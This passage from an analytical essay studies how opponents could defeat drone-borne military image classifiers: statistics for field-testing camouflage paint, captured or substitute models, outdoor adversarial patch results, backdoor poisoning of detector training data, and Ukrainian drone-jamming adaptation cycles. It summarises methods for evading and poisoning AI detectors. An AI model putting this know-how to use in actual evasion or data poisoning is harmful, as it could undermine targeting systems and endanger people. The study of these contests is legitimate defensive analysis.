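where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The two terms in the square bracket come to 1.20 and 0.51. Their sum squared is about 2.93, and dividing by 0.01 gives 294 journeys per group after rounding up, or 588 in all. With ten plain and ten painted journeys a day, the trial takes 30 days, and drones hit about 147 trucks while it runs.

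A small trial is much less reliable. With 30 journeys in each group, the opponent should expect nine hits on plain trucks and six on painted ones. But in roughly a quarter of such trials, the painted trucks would be hit at least as often as the plain ones, even though the paint works. If the paint did nothing, the painted group would still take at least three fewer hits than the plain group in roughly a quarter of trials.

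The size of the effect matters more than anything else, because the required number rises with the inverse square of the difference. The same test gives these figures:

| Plain trucks hit | Painted trucks hit | Journeys needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 36 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 30% | 20% | 294 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,251 |

A good countermeasure can fall in the bottom row if human operators find many of the targets themselves. Suppose drones hit 30 per cent of plain trucks, with operators searching by eye accounting for 20 percentage points and software for ten. Paint that halves the software's hits would be a serious problem for the defender's developers, but it would lower the total only to 25 per cent, and the opponent would need about 2,500 journeys to detect the improvement reliably.

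These figures also assume that the journeys are independent and that the groups differ only in their paint. Ten trucks in one convoy share the same road, weather and drones, so they provide much less information than ten separate trips. If officers send the painted trucks by the safer road, the road will account for part of any difference between the groups. The opponent can avoid this by choosing at random which trucks to paint, but a unit under daily attack may be unwilling to do so.

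An army can act on weaker evidence because paint is cheap. A one-sided test with a 10 per cent risk of adopting useless paint needs 169 journeys per group instead of 294. A commander may also skip the test and paint every truck, which is sensible if the paint probably does no harm.

The opponent faces the same problem when the defender updates the model. If a correction raises losses among painted trucks from 20 per cent back to 30, the opponent sees only a few weeks of higher losses, which more drones or better weather could also explain. The opponent may keep painting the old pattern long after it has stopped working.

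Laboratory attackers get far better feedback than an army in the field. Many attack programs submit an image, read the model's score, change the image slightly and submit it again. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a defence that alters the returned scores to steer this search in the wrong direction. After 100 queries, the defended model still classified 81 per cent of the images correctly. Attackers who knew about the defence reduced this to 57 per cent, though a revised version stayed above 76 per cent. A truck driver gets no score at all, so published success rates that depend on hundreds of queries are a poor guide to what an army can learn on a road.

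### Captured drones and substitute models

Capturing a working drone would remove much of the feedback problem. The opponent's engineers could show the same truck to the model with and without a change and compare the scores within seconds. Du and colleagues say an attacker might know everything about a model if its owner took it from a known open-source project, or if the attacker has obtained the device and can reverse-engineer it. Attack drones that carry the model fly towards the opponent, and some will come down without exploding. Project Maven's first models ran on ground computers, which are harder to capture.

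A crash may destroy the memory, though, and the manufacturer may have encrypted it. The captured copy also becomes outdated once the defender retrains, so the opponent may need another capture for each major update. Until then, the opponent's copy is similar to the fielded model but not identical.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, examined how much such partial knowledge helps an attacker. The defender is a port whose cameras look for uncrewed attack boats. He tested patterned hull patches in software under three levels of access: the attacker knew the model fully, knew a different-sized model from the same family, or knew only a model with a different architecture. The patches hid the boat in at most 29 per cent of attempts, and less often as the attacker's access decreased. No patch made the detector relabel a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 configurations.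 The training and test images included only 300 labelled attack boats, so the exact rates may not carry over to other models.

Reifschneider also points out that an attacker who physically disguises a boat needs no access to the model. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats for attacks, and some of their craft carried dummies that could make them look crewed. The attackers only had to know what a fishing boat looks like. But this kind of disguise is easier where there is a lot of ordinary traffic, and a heavy military truck may not have a convincing civilian double.

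Engineers without a captured model can train a substitute on similar images, develop a pattern that fools it and hope that the pattern also works on the real one. Such a test setup can be modest. For *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a US Army technical note, Yu and Chopra used 1/35-scale plastic models and a smartphone camera to study how changes in appearance affect the recognition of two American armoured vehicles.

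The evidence on whether patterns transfer to unknown models is mixed. Du and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that patterns developed against one detector, YOLOv2, did not transfer well to its successor or to a detector of a different design. More recent attack programs use several substitutes at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns developed on two detectors substantially degraded others that were not used to develop them. Those tests used road scenes, for which public images are plentiful. An opponent with few pictures from the defender's drones would find it harder to build a good substitute.

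### What happens to the effect outdoors

A pattern that works on a computer still has to survive printing or painting, sunlight, dirt and a moving camera. Du and colleagues ran one of the first outdoor tests of such patterns filmed from above. With full access to a car detector, they developed patterns using pictures of the street and car park where they would test them. They printed the patterns, put them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them, and filmed from a building about 40 metres up and a drone at 60 metres. The table compares the average fall in the detector's confidence score on edited pictures with the fall outdoors.

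| Scene and position of pattern | On edited pictures | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, ground around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 88% | 25–79% |

The digital and outdoor tests used slightly different measures, so small differences between their results mean little. In the street, patterns on roofs worked almost as well outdoors as in the digital test. Patterns on the ground had done better than roof patterns digitally but lost much of their effect outdoors. In the car park, the effect depended heavily on the car, but the white and grey cars stood in the sun and the blue one in shade, so the effect of paint colour can't be separated from that of lighting. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. One car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29, well under the team's threshold of 0.5.

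This is good evidence that evasion from the air is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would work in war. The attackers knew the model, the place and the height of the camera, and they controlled the cars. Woo and Lee print the same outdoor figures, so their paper does not independently confirm the result.

Newer physical tests often use miniatures. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put camouflage on a 1:18-scale car and reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against three groups of detectors. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto small 3D-printed scenes and reports 100 per cent success, but on so few samples that a single detection could noticeably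 change the usual accuracy measure. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used printed patterns on 1:24-scale cars for its real-world tests. Tests on model cars leave out field conditions such as mud on the vehicle and compressed video from a moving drone.

*VFACamou* (2026) describes printed clothing for soldiers that is intended to fool drone surveillance, and reports significantly lower detection rates with several detectors. It also points out that people easily notice earlier patterns, a problem the striped trucks share. If an operator is searching the same video, a pattern that defeats the software may increase the number of hits.

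### Fixed detectors and adaptive attackers

In most of these trials, the detector stays the same while the attacker looks for a weakness. Developers of defences often make the opposite mistake, adding a protection and then testing it with the old attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) accept a test against an attacker unaware of the defence only as a sanity check, because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard." They expect an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, to do substantially better in almost every case. If it does not, they suspect the evaluators built a poor attack.

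Adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which cites two studies from 2018 and the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that attack algorithms have advanced rapidly, but that methods for evaluating them have not kept pace in rigour. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) is mainly about language models, but it also covers image classifiers, and judges that progress over the previous decade was slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to an image.

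For a drone developer, then, a high score on striped trucks confirms that the update handles stripes but gives little indication of how long the next pattern will take to appear. To estimate that, a test team would have to keep attacking the corrected model with new patterns that the developers had not seen.

But the laboratory results probably overstate what a paint workshop can do quickly. The attackers who broke those defences typically knew how they worked and could test as often as they liked. An opponent that has recently captured a classifier has similar advantages, but one that relies on seeing which trucks return does not. A defence that keeps changing may also do better than the fixed ones tested. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) let both sides adapt in experiments on small images. Its adaptive attack clearly beat the other defences but had very limited success against one that was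 also adapting.

### How a working pattern spreads

Reports on the striped trucks do not show how quickly the paint spread. The speed depends on whether one depot or many workshops do the painting. A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 trucks would take 300 days to paint at a single depot that handles ten a day, but 15 days if 100 workshops each painted two a day. A photograph on Telegram is enough to pass on the design, and painters need no common software or secure network.

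Such copying is imprecise. One workshop may have only white paint, and another may prefer swirls. Altered stripes may still work if the original ones fooled the model only because they were unfamiliar, but a pattern tuned to a particular model may depend on details that a copyist gets wrong. Variation also makes it harder to learn what works. A unit with 20 trucks can't collect 588 journeys in a few days, so it has to pool its results with other units. Pooling makes sense only if the trucks carry roughly the same design and somebody keeps honest records of journeys by both plain and painted trucks.

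If an opponent quickly paints stripes on every truck on the route, it has no plain trucks left for comparison. A fall in losses might then be due to the paint, fewer drones or a week of fog. Leaving some trucks plain for longer would preserve the comparison, but the opponent would have to justify the possible extra risk to their drivers.

When a countermeasure is in software, a radar operator can change the signal with a new file, which may reach every radar of the same type in a day if the network works. The opponent will also want to test that the radar still finds aircraft with the new signal.

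### Misleading the retraining data

The opponent can also interfere with what the defender learns, most easily by controlling what the drones film. In a hypothetical example, the opponent paints spirals on a few wrecks and leaves them beside a road. The defender records them, labels thousands of frames and retrains, but no working truck ever carries a spiral. The opponent has wasted several days of the defender's time without needing to use a computer.

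Poisoning goes further by altering the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label. The model learns to connect the mark with that label, and the attacker can later put the mark on a real vehicle.

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a coloured patch to part of the training set and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They measured how often the trained model classified objects in patched test images as military trucks. The table also gives the F1 score on clean images, which combines missed and wrong identifications and is 100 per cent for a perfect model. The ranges cover two detectors and several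 patch sizes, except at 20 per cent, where the team tested only the newer detector.

| Training images altered | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86% |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77% |

The attack needed a large share of the data, and by the point where it succeeded half the time, the model had become so bad that any regression test should catch it. The model also often mislabelled clean images as trucks, sometimes more often than patched ones, so the false labels may have done more damage than the patch. Liezenga and colleagues doubt how practical the attack is. To alter 20 per cent of an archive of 5 million frames, like the one on Ukraine's training platform, an attacker would have to change a million frames and their labels without anyone noticing.

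The new images a defender collects after a countermeasure appears are a much easier target. There may be only a few thousand frames, and the opponent has chosen how nearly every vehicle in them looks. The opponent still does not choose the labels, although the TNO experiment assumed it could change them. Liezenga and colleagues describe poisoning that leaves the labels correct as more realistic but harder, because the changes must affect the model without a person noticing them. An opponent who only paints vehicles would therefore find it easier to waste the defender's time than to install a reliable backdoor.

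If an attacker gets several backdoors into a model, one correction may not remove them all. *NNoculation* (2020) considers an attacker who has trained a model to react to several marks, such as lipstick and sunglasses on pictures of faces, and uses them one after another. Retraining the model against lipstick and eyebrow marks stopped those from working, but the defence had to retrain it again once the attacker switched to sunglasses. In a military contest, each new mark would add another delay while the model was updated.

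Defenders can check new data before training. The TNO team's method uses a program that compresses and rebuilds ordinary photographs. The program rebuilds unfamiliar areas badly, so a large error suggests that someone has added a patch. Given one patched and one clean image from the military set, the method produced a larger error for the patched one about 94 per cent of the time.

A newly painted truck also looks unfamiliar, so a check for unusual areas will probably flag many of the frames the developers need most. A person will then have to decide whether each flagged frame shows a real countermeasure, shows a staged one or is a manipulated file. If the check flags 2,000 of 5,000 new frames and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes almost 17 hours, or about two working days.

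Two more days raise the exposed share only from 75 to 76 per cent for the slow defender in the earlier example, who needs 30 days against an opponent who adapts in ten. For a defender who needs six days, the share rises from 38 to 44 per cent. Several reviewers could do the work in an afternoon, but they would still have to know which vehicles the opponent uses, and finding out may take another reconnaissance flight.

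## What do the adaptation cycles measured in Ukraine show?

Estimates of how quickly each side in the war in Ukraine adapts to the other range from two days to six months. Nearly all of them concern drones, jammers and guided munitions rather than classifiers, and they do not all measure the same interval. They are still the nearest thing to field data on the update delay and the adaptation delay.

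### The published estimates

Two of the estimates come from an early 2026 article by the journalist David Axe for the think tank CEPA. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, had concluded the previous summer that both sides were developing new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the usual cycle at "a few months", but said the two sides sometimes cut it to a few weeks, for instance when the Russians experiment with radio frequencies.

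In *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Watling concluded that a drone system needs changes to its software, behavioural logic, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee, Patt (2024) said that users had to reprogram or replace a Ukrainian radio after about three months. In *Speed and Risk*, Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) put Ukraine's average innovation cycle at six months. They also relay a claim by Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone manufacturer TAF Industries, that Ukrainian firms work on a weekly cycle.

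Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russian changes trail Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainians and Australians from the armed forces, government and industry, describes innovation cycles of weeks. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn quote the analysts Elina Ribakova and Lucas Risinger, who wrote that a Ukrainian product could go from prototype to the front "within weeks".

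| Author | Period | Technology | Estimate | Start and end of the clock | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watling | To early 2024 | Drone software, sensors, radios | 6–12 weeks | One necessary update to the next | Analyst's study |
| Patt, in writing | To March 2024 | Radios | About 3 months | Radio in use to reprogramming or replacement | Credits Watling |
| Patt, in writing | To March 2024 | New weapons | About 2 weeks | Peak performance to first countermeasures | Credits Watling |
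| Bendett, in CEPA | Summer 2025 | Drones and defences against them | 2 weeks to 3 months | Not defined | Analyst's survey |
| Kirichenko, in CEPA | Summer 2025 | Drones and jamming | A few months, at times a few weeks | Not defined | Correspondent's judgement |
| Defense.info | 2022 to mid-2025 | Russian changes in general | 3–6 months | Ukrainian innovation to Russian change | No source given |
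| Defense.info | 2024–25 | Russian countermeasures | 2–3 days | Ukrainian innovation to Russian counter | No source given |
| Molloy | Mid-2024 to mid-2026 | Uncrewed systems | Weeks | Not defined | Interviews |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | To early 2026 | Drones | 6 months on average | Battlefield feedback to improved design | Earlier publication, field visits |
| Yakovenko, in Schwennesen and colleagues | March 2026 | Drones | 1 week | One product version to the next | Manufacturer's claim |
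| Ribakova and Risinger, in Horowitz and colleagues | Since 2022 | Defence products | Weeks | Prototype to front line | Analysts' description |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different intervals. A prototype that reaches the front within weeks may address a problem that soldiers reported a year earlier. A manufacturer that changes its drone every week may be fitting a cheaper motor rather than responding to the enemy. The time a radio works before jamming defeats it is close to the adaptation delay, and the time its users then wait for a fix is the update delay. Bendett's and Kirichenko's cycles could be either delay or their sum.

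The share of time a drone is exposed to effective jamming depends heavily on how much of each round its owner needs to restore the link. In a hypothetical 12-week round, jamming works for 17 per cent of the time if the owner needs two weeks, and 83 per cent if the owner needs ten. An observer could accurately describe either case as a three-month cycle.

Some of the figures also differ between accounts. Patt's written statement gives three months as the life of Ukrainian radios, but in the transcript of the same hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), he says about three weeks. Defense One's *Today’s battles happen at the pace of software* (2024) printed the three-week figure. Patt probably misspoke, since Lord and Patt also give three months in *Compiling Advantage*. Patt credits his Ukrainian examples to Watling, so Watling, Patt, and Lord and Patt are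 closer to one source than to three independent ones.

Axe's figures are similarly inconsistent. He writes that analysts put the cycle at a few weeks, but also that technology in Ukraine evolves 12 times faster than an American development cycle of three or four years, which would make the cycle three to four months.

The claim about the Russian lag is the weakest in the table. Defense.info gives no source for the three to six months, and the same article also reports that Russian forces needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation in early 2023 but as little as two or three days by 2024–25. Both could be true if they describe different activities. Russian soldiers might retune a jammer in three days and still need five months to build their own version of a Ukrainian drone. But the article doesn't draw that distinction, so neither number is very useful for estimating a delay.

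### Who gives the estimates

Several of these people benefit if the cycle sounds short. Yakovenko sells drones, and he was answering the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Lego. Yakovenko said his industry makes changes weekly, while European firms take three to five years to certify even a minor upgrade. Patt told Congress about his ties to technology companies and argued in his testimony for faster approval of military software. Schwennesen, who holds a medal from the Ukrainian parliament, based part of his account on a visit to a workshop run by an elite unit. The visit could show him what is possible, but that workshop probably works faster than most.

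People also remember fast cases more readily. A technician is more likely to tell an interviewer about the jammer his unit beat in three days than about the one that still brings down half the unit's drones.

Even a complete list of updates would make adaptation look faster than it is, because workshops that update more often contribute more entries. If two workshops each supplied half the front, one updating its drones every week and the other every 26 weeks, they would produce 52 updates and two updates in a year. The average interval across all 54 updates would be just under two weeks, but the average across the two workshops would be 13.5 weeks, and half the units would depend on the slower one.

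The three exchanges below have at least some dates. In each, the drone or munition is analogous to the classifier, since its owner has to keep it working against a countermeasure, in this case jamming.

### Changing frequencies to escape jamming

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it over one radio link and watches its camera over another. A jammer breaks the control link by sending the drone's receiver a stronger signal than the pilot's. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer one kilometre from the drone arrives 100 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful control transmitter ten kilometres away. As the drone nears its target, it usually gets closer to the jammer and further from the pilot.

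In 2023, drone control links mainly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy. Russian troops brought down large numbers of Ukrainian drones with portable jammers, which they carried or set up in trenches. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* cites a RUSI estimate of at least one major jammer for every ten kilometres of front. The 10,000 drones a month in its title are losses from all causes, not just jamming.

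Ukraine responded in spring 2024 by scaling up two software programs, MILELRS for the drone's radio receiver and MILBETA for its flight controller. Small teams had adapted both from civilian programs, and technicians could load them onto parts that units already used. The early versions encrypted the control signal, changed frequency and switched between several receivers. Schwennesen and colleagues write that Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky and that the Russians had to change their approach.

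The fix came into large-scale use in spring 2024. Schwennesen and colleagues do not say when it was first flown, so how long it took to spread is unknown. By 2026 a great many Ukrainian teams relied on the two programs, and the Russians had recovered the software and were trying to use it themselves.

A Russian case better shows how long general use can lag behind invention. By 2023 a developer named Aleksandr Barashkov had seen the need for encrypted control links, and his company built one called Kuznechik, or Grasshopper. By his account, the military's procurement authorities at first derided it and kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios. Kuznechik later did well in the fighting around Kursk, which began in August 2024. At least seven months therefore passed between Barashkov's seeing the need and that success, and much of the delay had nothing to do with engineering.

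Drone builders also spread their control links across more of the spectrum. By 2024–25, the links used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads its power over those 900 megahertz instead of, say, 20 puts only one forty-fifth as much into each megahertz, so covering the whole range takes many more jammers. Molloy found that jamming coverage along the front still had gaps. Spreading the links out worked for longer than switching from one frequency to another would have, because jammer operators could not counter it by retuning.

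The Russians turned to jamming the video link, because if they could fill the pilot's screen with static, they did not need to take control of the drone. Ukrainian engineers responded by moving some video to between 10 and 12 gigahertz, where satellite signals hide it, and by flying relay drones that keep the pilot's receiver away from the jamming. Others switched from analogue to digital video, which is harder to intercept.

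Many drones do not have these video fixes. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reports that analogue video still dominated on front-line attack drones when he visited a workshop in January 2026. Digital video costs more and has a longer delay, and a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make the pilot miss. He called video an acute vulnerability for both sides. Units with the right equipment may have waited a few weeks for the update, while many others were still waiting well over a year after the Russians changed targets.

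### Replacing the radio with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries both control signals and video, so there is no radio link to jam. Switching from radio to fibre requires a spool of fibre for every drone, new electronics and pilots who can fly a drone with a cable trailing behind it.

Defense.info dates Russia's introduction of fibre-optic drones to 2024 and says they temporarily reversed Ukrainian advantages in contested areas such as Kursk. It contradicts itself on which side used them first, saying in one place that Ukraine's drones forced Russia to respond in kind and in another that Russia moved first. It gives no month for either side's first use, so readers cannot work out from it how long the other side took to copy the idea.

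The date of general use is also unclear. In January 2026 Schwennesen called fibre-optic drones "no longer niche", but still described them as a growing subset of the drones that carry munitions. Even if the first ones appeared in the last days of 2024, they were not standard after a year of production. Not every unit needs them, since the cable is most useful where jamming is heavy, but adoption has taken much longer than a week or two.

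The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that Russia's allies, especially China, enabled it to develop and mass-produce drones that better resist electronic warfare. The institute urged Ukraine to invest in weapons that physically stop drones. Ukraine has hung nets along important supply roads. Jamming crews cannot stop cable-controlled drones by updating their software, so the adaptation delay now includes the time needed to buy and install other defenses.

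Engineers kept changing the drones after that. The Russians packed the spool's hollow core with explosives, and the Ukrainians used it for electronics. Both changes would count as iterations in a manufacturer's log, but neither was a response to a countermeasure.

### Guided munitions that lost their accuracy

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. The satellite signal is faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a Russian jammer can drown it out and the shell loses its guidance. The fall in the shell's hit rate is one of the most repeated figures from the war, but sources disagree on it. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024. Kyiv Post cites figures that The New York Times published from reports on nearly 3,000 shells.

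| Account | Earlier hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | 6 weeks |
| House Armed Services Committee, Patt speaking | 70% | 6% | "A few months" |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months of 2023 |
| New York Times figures in Kyiv Post | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |

The newspapers' figures deserve more weight because they are dated and describe what Ukraine's military recorded. By those figures, the fall took about seven months. Patt's six weeks might still describe the steepest part of the fall, and Patt's 70 per cent might come from an earlier period, but Patt dates neither figure.

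The final 6 per cent is uncertain as well. It depends on observers seeing where shells landed, and the assessment warns that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many of those landed unobserved. If observers had seen 50 shells in August and counted three hits, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 16 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 55 per cent, so chance cannot explain the drop. A change in where crews used the shells might explain part of it, for example if the last users were in the most heavily jammed sectors.

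By spring 2024, Ukraine had still received no working correction for Excalibur, so the update delay had lasted at least eight months from the August low. Ukrainian artillerymen had largely given up the shells, which also took longer to prepare than ordinary ones, and the United States had stopped sending them in late 2023. An average of completed cycles leaves out unfinished cases like this one, which makes adaptation look faster than it was.

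The bombs known as JDAMs provide a completed round. A JDAM kit adds GPS guidance to an ordinary bomb. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* described leaked American documents suggesting that Russian jamming was affecting the weapon, and The Washington Post's assessments supply a sequence:

1. Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, to Russia's surprise.
2. Within weeks, success rates dropped, with misses of between 20 metres and more than a kilometre.
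3. The United States and manufacturers delivered more resistant guidance systems in May.
4. Russian forces increased their countermeasures over the summer, and hit rates reached a low in July.

If the jamming began to work in mid-March and the improved systems arrived in mid-May, the update delay was two months. If stronger jamming was then working by mid-June, the adaptation delay was one month and the exposed share was 67 per cent. If it took until mid-July, the adaptation delay was two months and the exposed share was 50 per cent. Some squadrons may have received the improved systems later than May, so the real update delay may have been longer.

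This round is the best dated of the three exchanges, but it also shows a limit of the measure. The bombs' hit rate stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year, so jamming could be "working" in that it lowered accuracy, even while most bombs still hit.

An American defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained that the process was bureaucratic. The one fix with known dates took about two months, so the American official was probably describing simpler changes, such as advice on how to use a weapon.

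According to the assessments, the GBU-39, a small American bomb, hit its target almost 90 per cent of the time because its size makes it harder to detect and intercept. But Ukraine first received it in November 2023, so the Russians had at most about five months to adapt to it before the last assessments were written. One Ukrainian official expected the Russians to learn to counter the weapons that still worked, and officials thought those weapons would lose effectiveness within a year.

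### What a trained model needs that a radio does not

None of these exchanges involved retraining a classifier, and no estimate in the table comes from a trained-model update with a known start and end, whether the model recognises images, drone sounds or radio signals. The closest case is the recognition-software patch that Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers reportedly issued in mid-2022, but it lacks exact dates.

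Failures are easier to notice with radios than with classifiers. A drone pilot whose screen turns to static knows within seconds that something is wrong, and can tell a technician that evening which frequency he was using. A jamming crew can often watch the drone fall. When a classifier misses a truck, its operators and the surviving driver get much less feedback, so both delays are likely to be longer for classifiers than for radios. The radio figures do not show which delay grows more.

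The fixes also need different inputs. A technician changing a control frequency needs to know which parts of the spectrum are quiet and has to load new settings. Cable-guided drones need fibre to be manufactured and delivered. Training a new model requires labelled images of the countermeasure.

A pilot can test a new radio frequency by flying and go back to the old one if it fails. The change has little effect on anything else the drone does. A retrained model needs a full regression test, because a short flight over a few trucks will not reveal new false alarms on civilian vans.

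Patt reports that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50 per cent "efficiency" with their drones, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20 per cent. He does not define efficiency, and units that can recruit programmers may also have better pilots. Even if programming explains the whole gap, the advantage might not carry over to classifiers. A brigade's programmer can change a radio setting alone but would need images from other brigades to retrain a model well.

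Adaptation in Ukraine is also fast partly because changes get less review. Schwennesen and colleagues describe technicians who modify systems in the field, sometimes immediately before use, so the weapon no longer matches the version examined earlier. They warn that it may be unclear whether the designer, the modifier, the operator or the commander is responsible for a mistake. An army that has to verify a changed targeting model before using it could still be slower, even if it copied the Ukrainian workshops.

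Small drones may make it easier for a classifier's owner to distribute a corrected model, because they are used up quickly. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. A manufacturer can install the corrected model on new drones while troops use up the old ones. At that rate, a hypothetical stock of 400,000 older drones would be gone in about two months, and the changeover would be faster if technicians updated some of them. New radios can spread the same way, without a recall, so this part of the Ukrainian experience applies to both radios and classifiers.

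CEPA's article describes one exchange closer to a classifier's problem because it concerned what a camera could see. Most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras, and in October 2025 Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog. In early November they broke through near Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four a day by the end of the month.

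Axe credits the cameras with ending the Russian advantage. They probably helped, but he gives no count of drones with and without them, and territorial gains also depend on the weather, reserves and losses. The cameras already existed, so the roughly two months measure how fast Ukraine could supply and fit them. A human pilot can recognise a truck in a thermal picture after a little practice, but the same picture would be out of distribution for a model trained only on daylight video. Its developers would have had to collect and label thermal images before the model could use the new camera.

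The changes in drone radios also countered software that detects drones by their transmissions. A detector trained on signals around 868 and 915 megahertz may not recognise one at 400, and may lack an antenna that receives it well. Its owner can record the new signals and retrain it. Soldiers used a simpler method against analogue drones, tuning a receiver to the usual video frequency to see the drone's own picture and where it was heading. Digital video made this significantly harder. Fibre-optic drones send neither control signals nor video by radio, so retraining a radio detector does not help detect them. The owner needs a different sensor, such as a camera or a microphone, and a model trained for it.

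Watling's figure of six to 12 weeks is reasonable for planning around a drone's radio. A developer who uses it to predict when the next paint scheme will defeat an image classifier assumes that truck crews learn about paint as quickly as jamming crews learn about radio links.

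## Who moves last when both sides update with delay?

Nobody has published both delays for a fielded classifier, but the formula for the exposed share, U / (U + A), shows how much each matters. The formula comes from a simple model in which the two sides take turns and each responds only to the other's latest change. The delays in the table are invented, though observers of drones in Ukraine have reported cycles of similar length.

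| Update delay, U | Adaptation delay, A | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 14 days | 75% |
| 7 days | 14 days | 33% |
| 7 days | 42 days | 14% |

Cutting the update delay from six weeks to one lowers the exposed share from 75 to 33 per cent. If the defender can also slow the opponent's adaptation from two weeks to six, the share falls to 14 per cent. To reach 14 per cent by updating faster alone, the defender would have to field each correction in two and a third days. Slowing the opponent by some factor lowers the share exactly as much as speeding up by the same factor, and it may be easier for a defender who already updates weekly.

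In practice, delays vary from round to round, and the long-run share of time the defender is exposed is the defender's average update delay divided by the sum of both sides' average delays. If the defender takes 42 days to update in one round and 7 in the next, while the adversary takes 14 and then 42 days to adapt, the defender is exposed for 49 days out of 105, or 47 per cent.

The model treats a countermeasure as either working or not, but paint might only lower the share of trucks that the software finds from 80 to 50 per cent. A defender with an exposed share of 75 per cent would then find 57.5 per cent of the trucks on average. The model also assumes that a correction reaches every unit on the same day. If units instead receive it at a steady rate between day 28 and day 42 of a 56-day round, the average wait is 35 days and the average exposed share is 63 per cent, not 75.

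An opponent can also run several countermeasures at once. If paint and decoys each have an exposed share of 33 per cent and their rounds are independent, at least one of them is working 56 per cent of the time. A defender who looks at each separately will therefore underestimate the total exposure.

### What the follower gains

Taking turns also leaves out choice, because each side just produces something that works. Game theory asks what a side should choose if it expects a response. The two-scheme paint game from the beginning is the easiest case. The defender loses 1 if the model covers the wrong scheme and nothing if it covers the right one:

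| | Green truck | Striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| Model covers green | 0 | 1 |
| Model covers stripes | 1 | 0 |

The opponent gains whatever the defender loses, which makes this a zero-sum game, and whoever moves second wins it. Writing L(t, m) for the defender's loss when the truck has paint t and the model is m, the general rule is the min-max inequality:

max over t of [min over m of L(t, m)] ≤ min over m of [max over t of L(t, m)]

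The left side is the defender's loss when the opponent commits first, and the right side is the defender's loss when the defender commits first. For any paint t and model m, the smallest loss the defender could have against that paint is at most L(t, m), which is at most the largest loss the opponent could inflict on that model. Since this holds for every paint and every model, the left side is no greater than the right. In a zero-sum game, committing second is therefore never worse than committing first, for either the defender or the opponent.

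Randomising can remove the follower's advantage. The effect is easier to see with models that fail only some of the time, so the next table gives invented miss rates for two such models.

| | Green truck | Striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained mostly on green | 10% missed | 60% missed |
| Model trained mostly on stripes | 50% missed | 15% missed |

If the defender has to load one model on every drone and the opponent finds out which, the defender's best choice is the stripes model, and the opponent's green trucks escape half the time. If the opponent has to paint every truck first, it chooses stripes and 15 per cent escape, so the defender cuts the escape rate by 35 percentage points by moving second.

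If the defender loads the green model on a random 41 per cent of its drones and the stripes model on the rest, the drones miss about 34 per cent of trucks however the trucks are painted, so the opponent gains nothing by learning the proportions and responding to them. The opponent can also hold the miss rate at about 34 per cent, whichever model the defender picks, by striping a random 47 per cent of its trucks. The order of play therefore doesn't matter when both sides can randomise.

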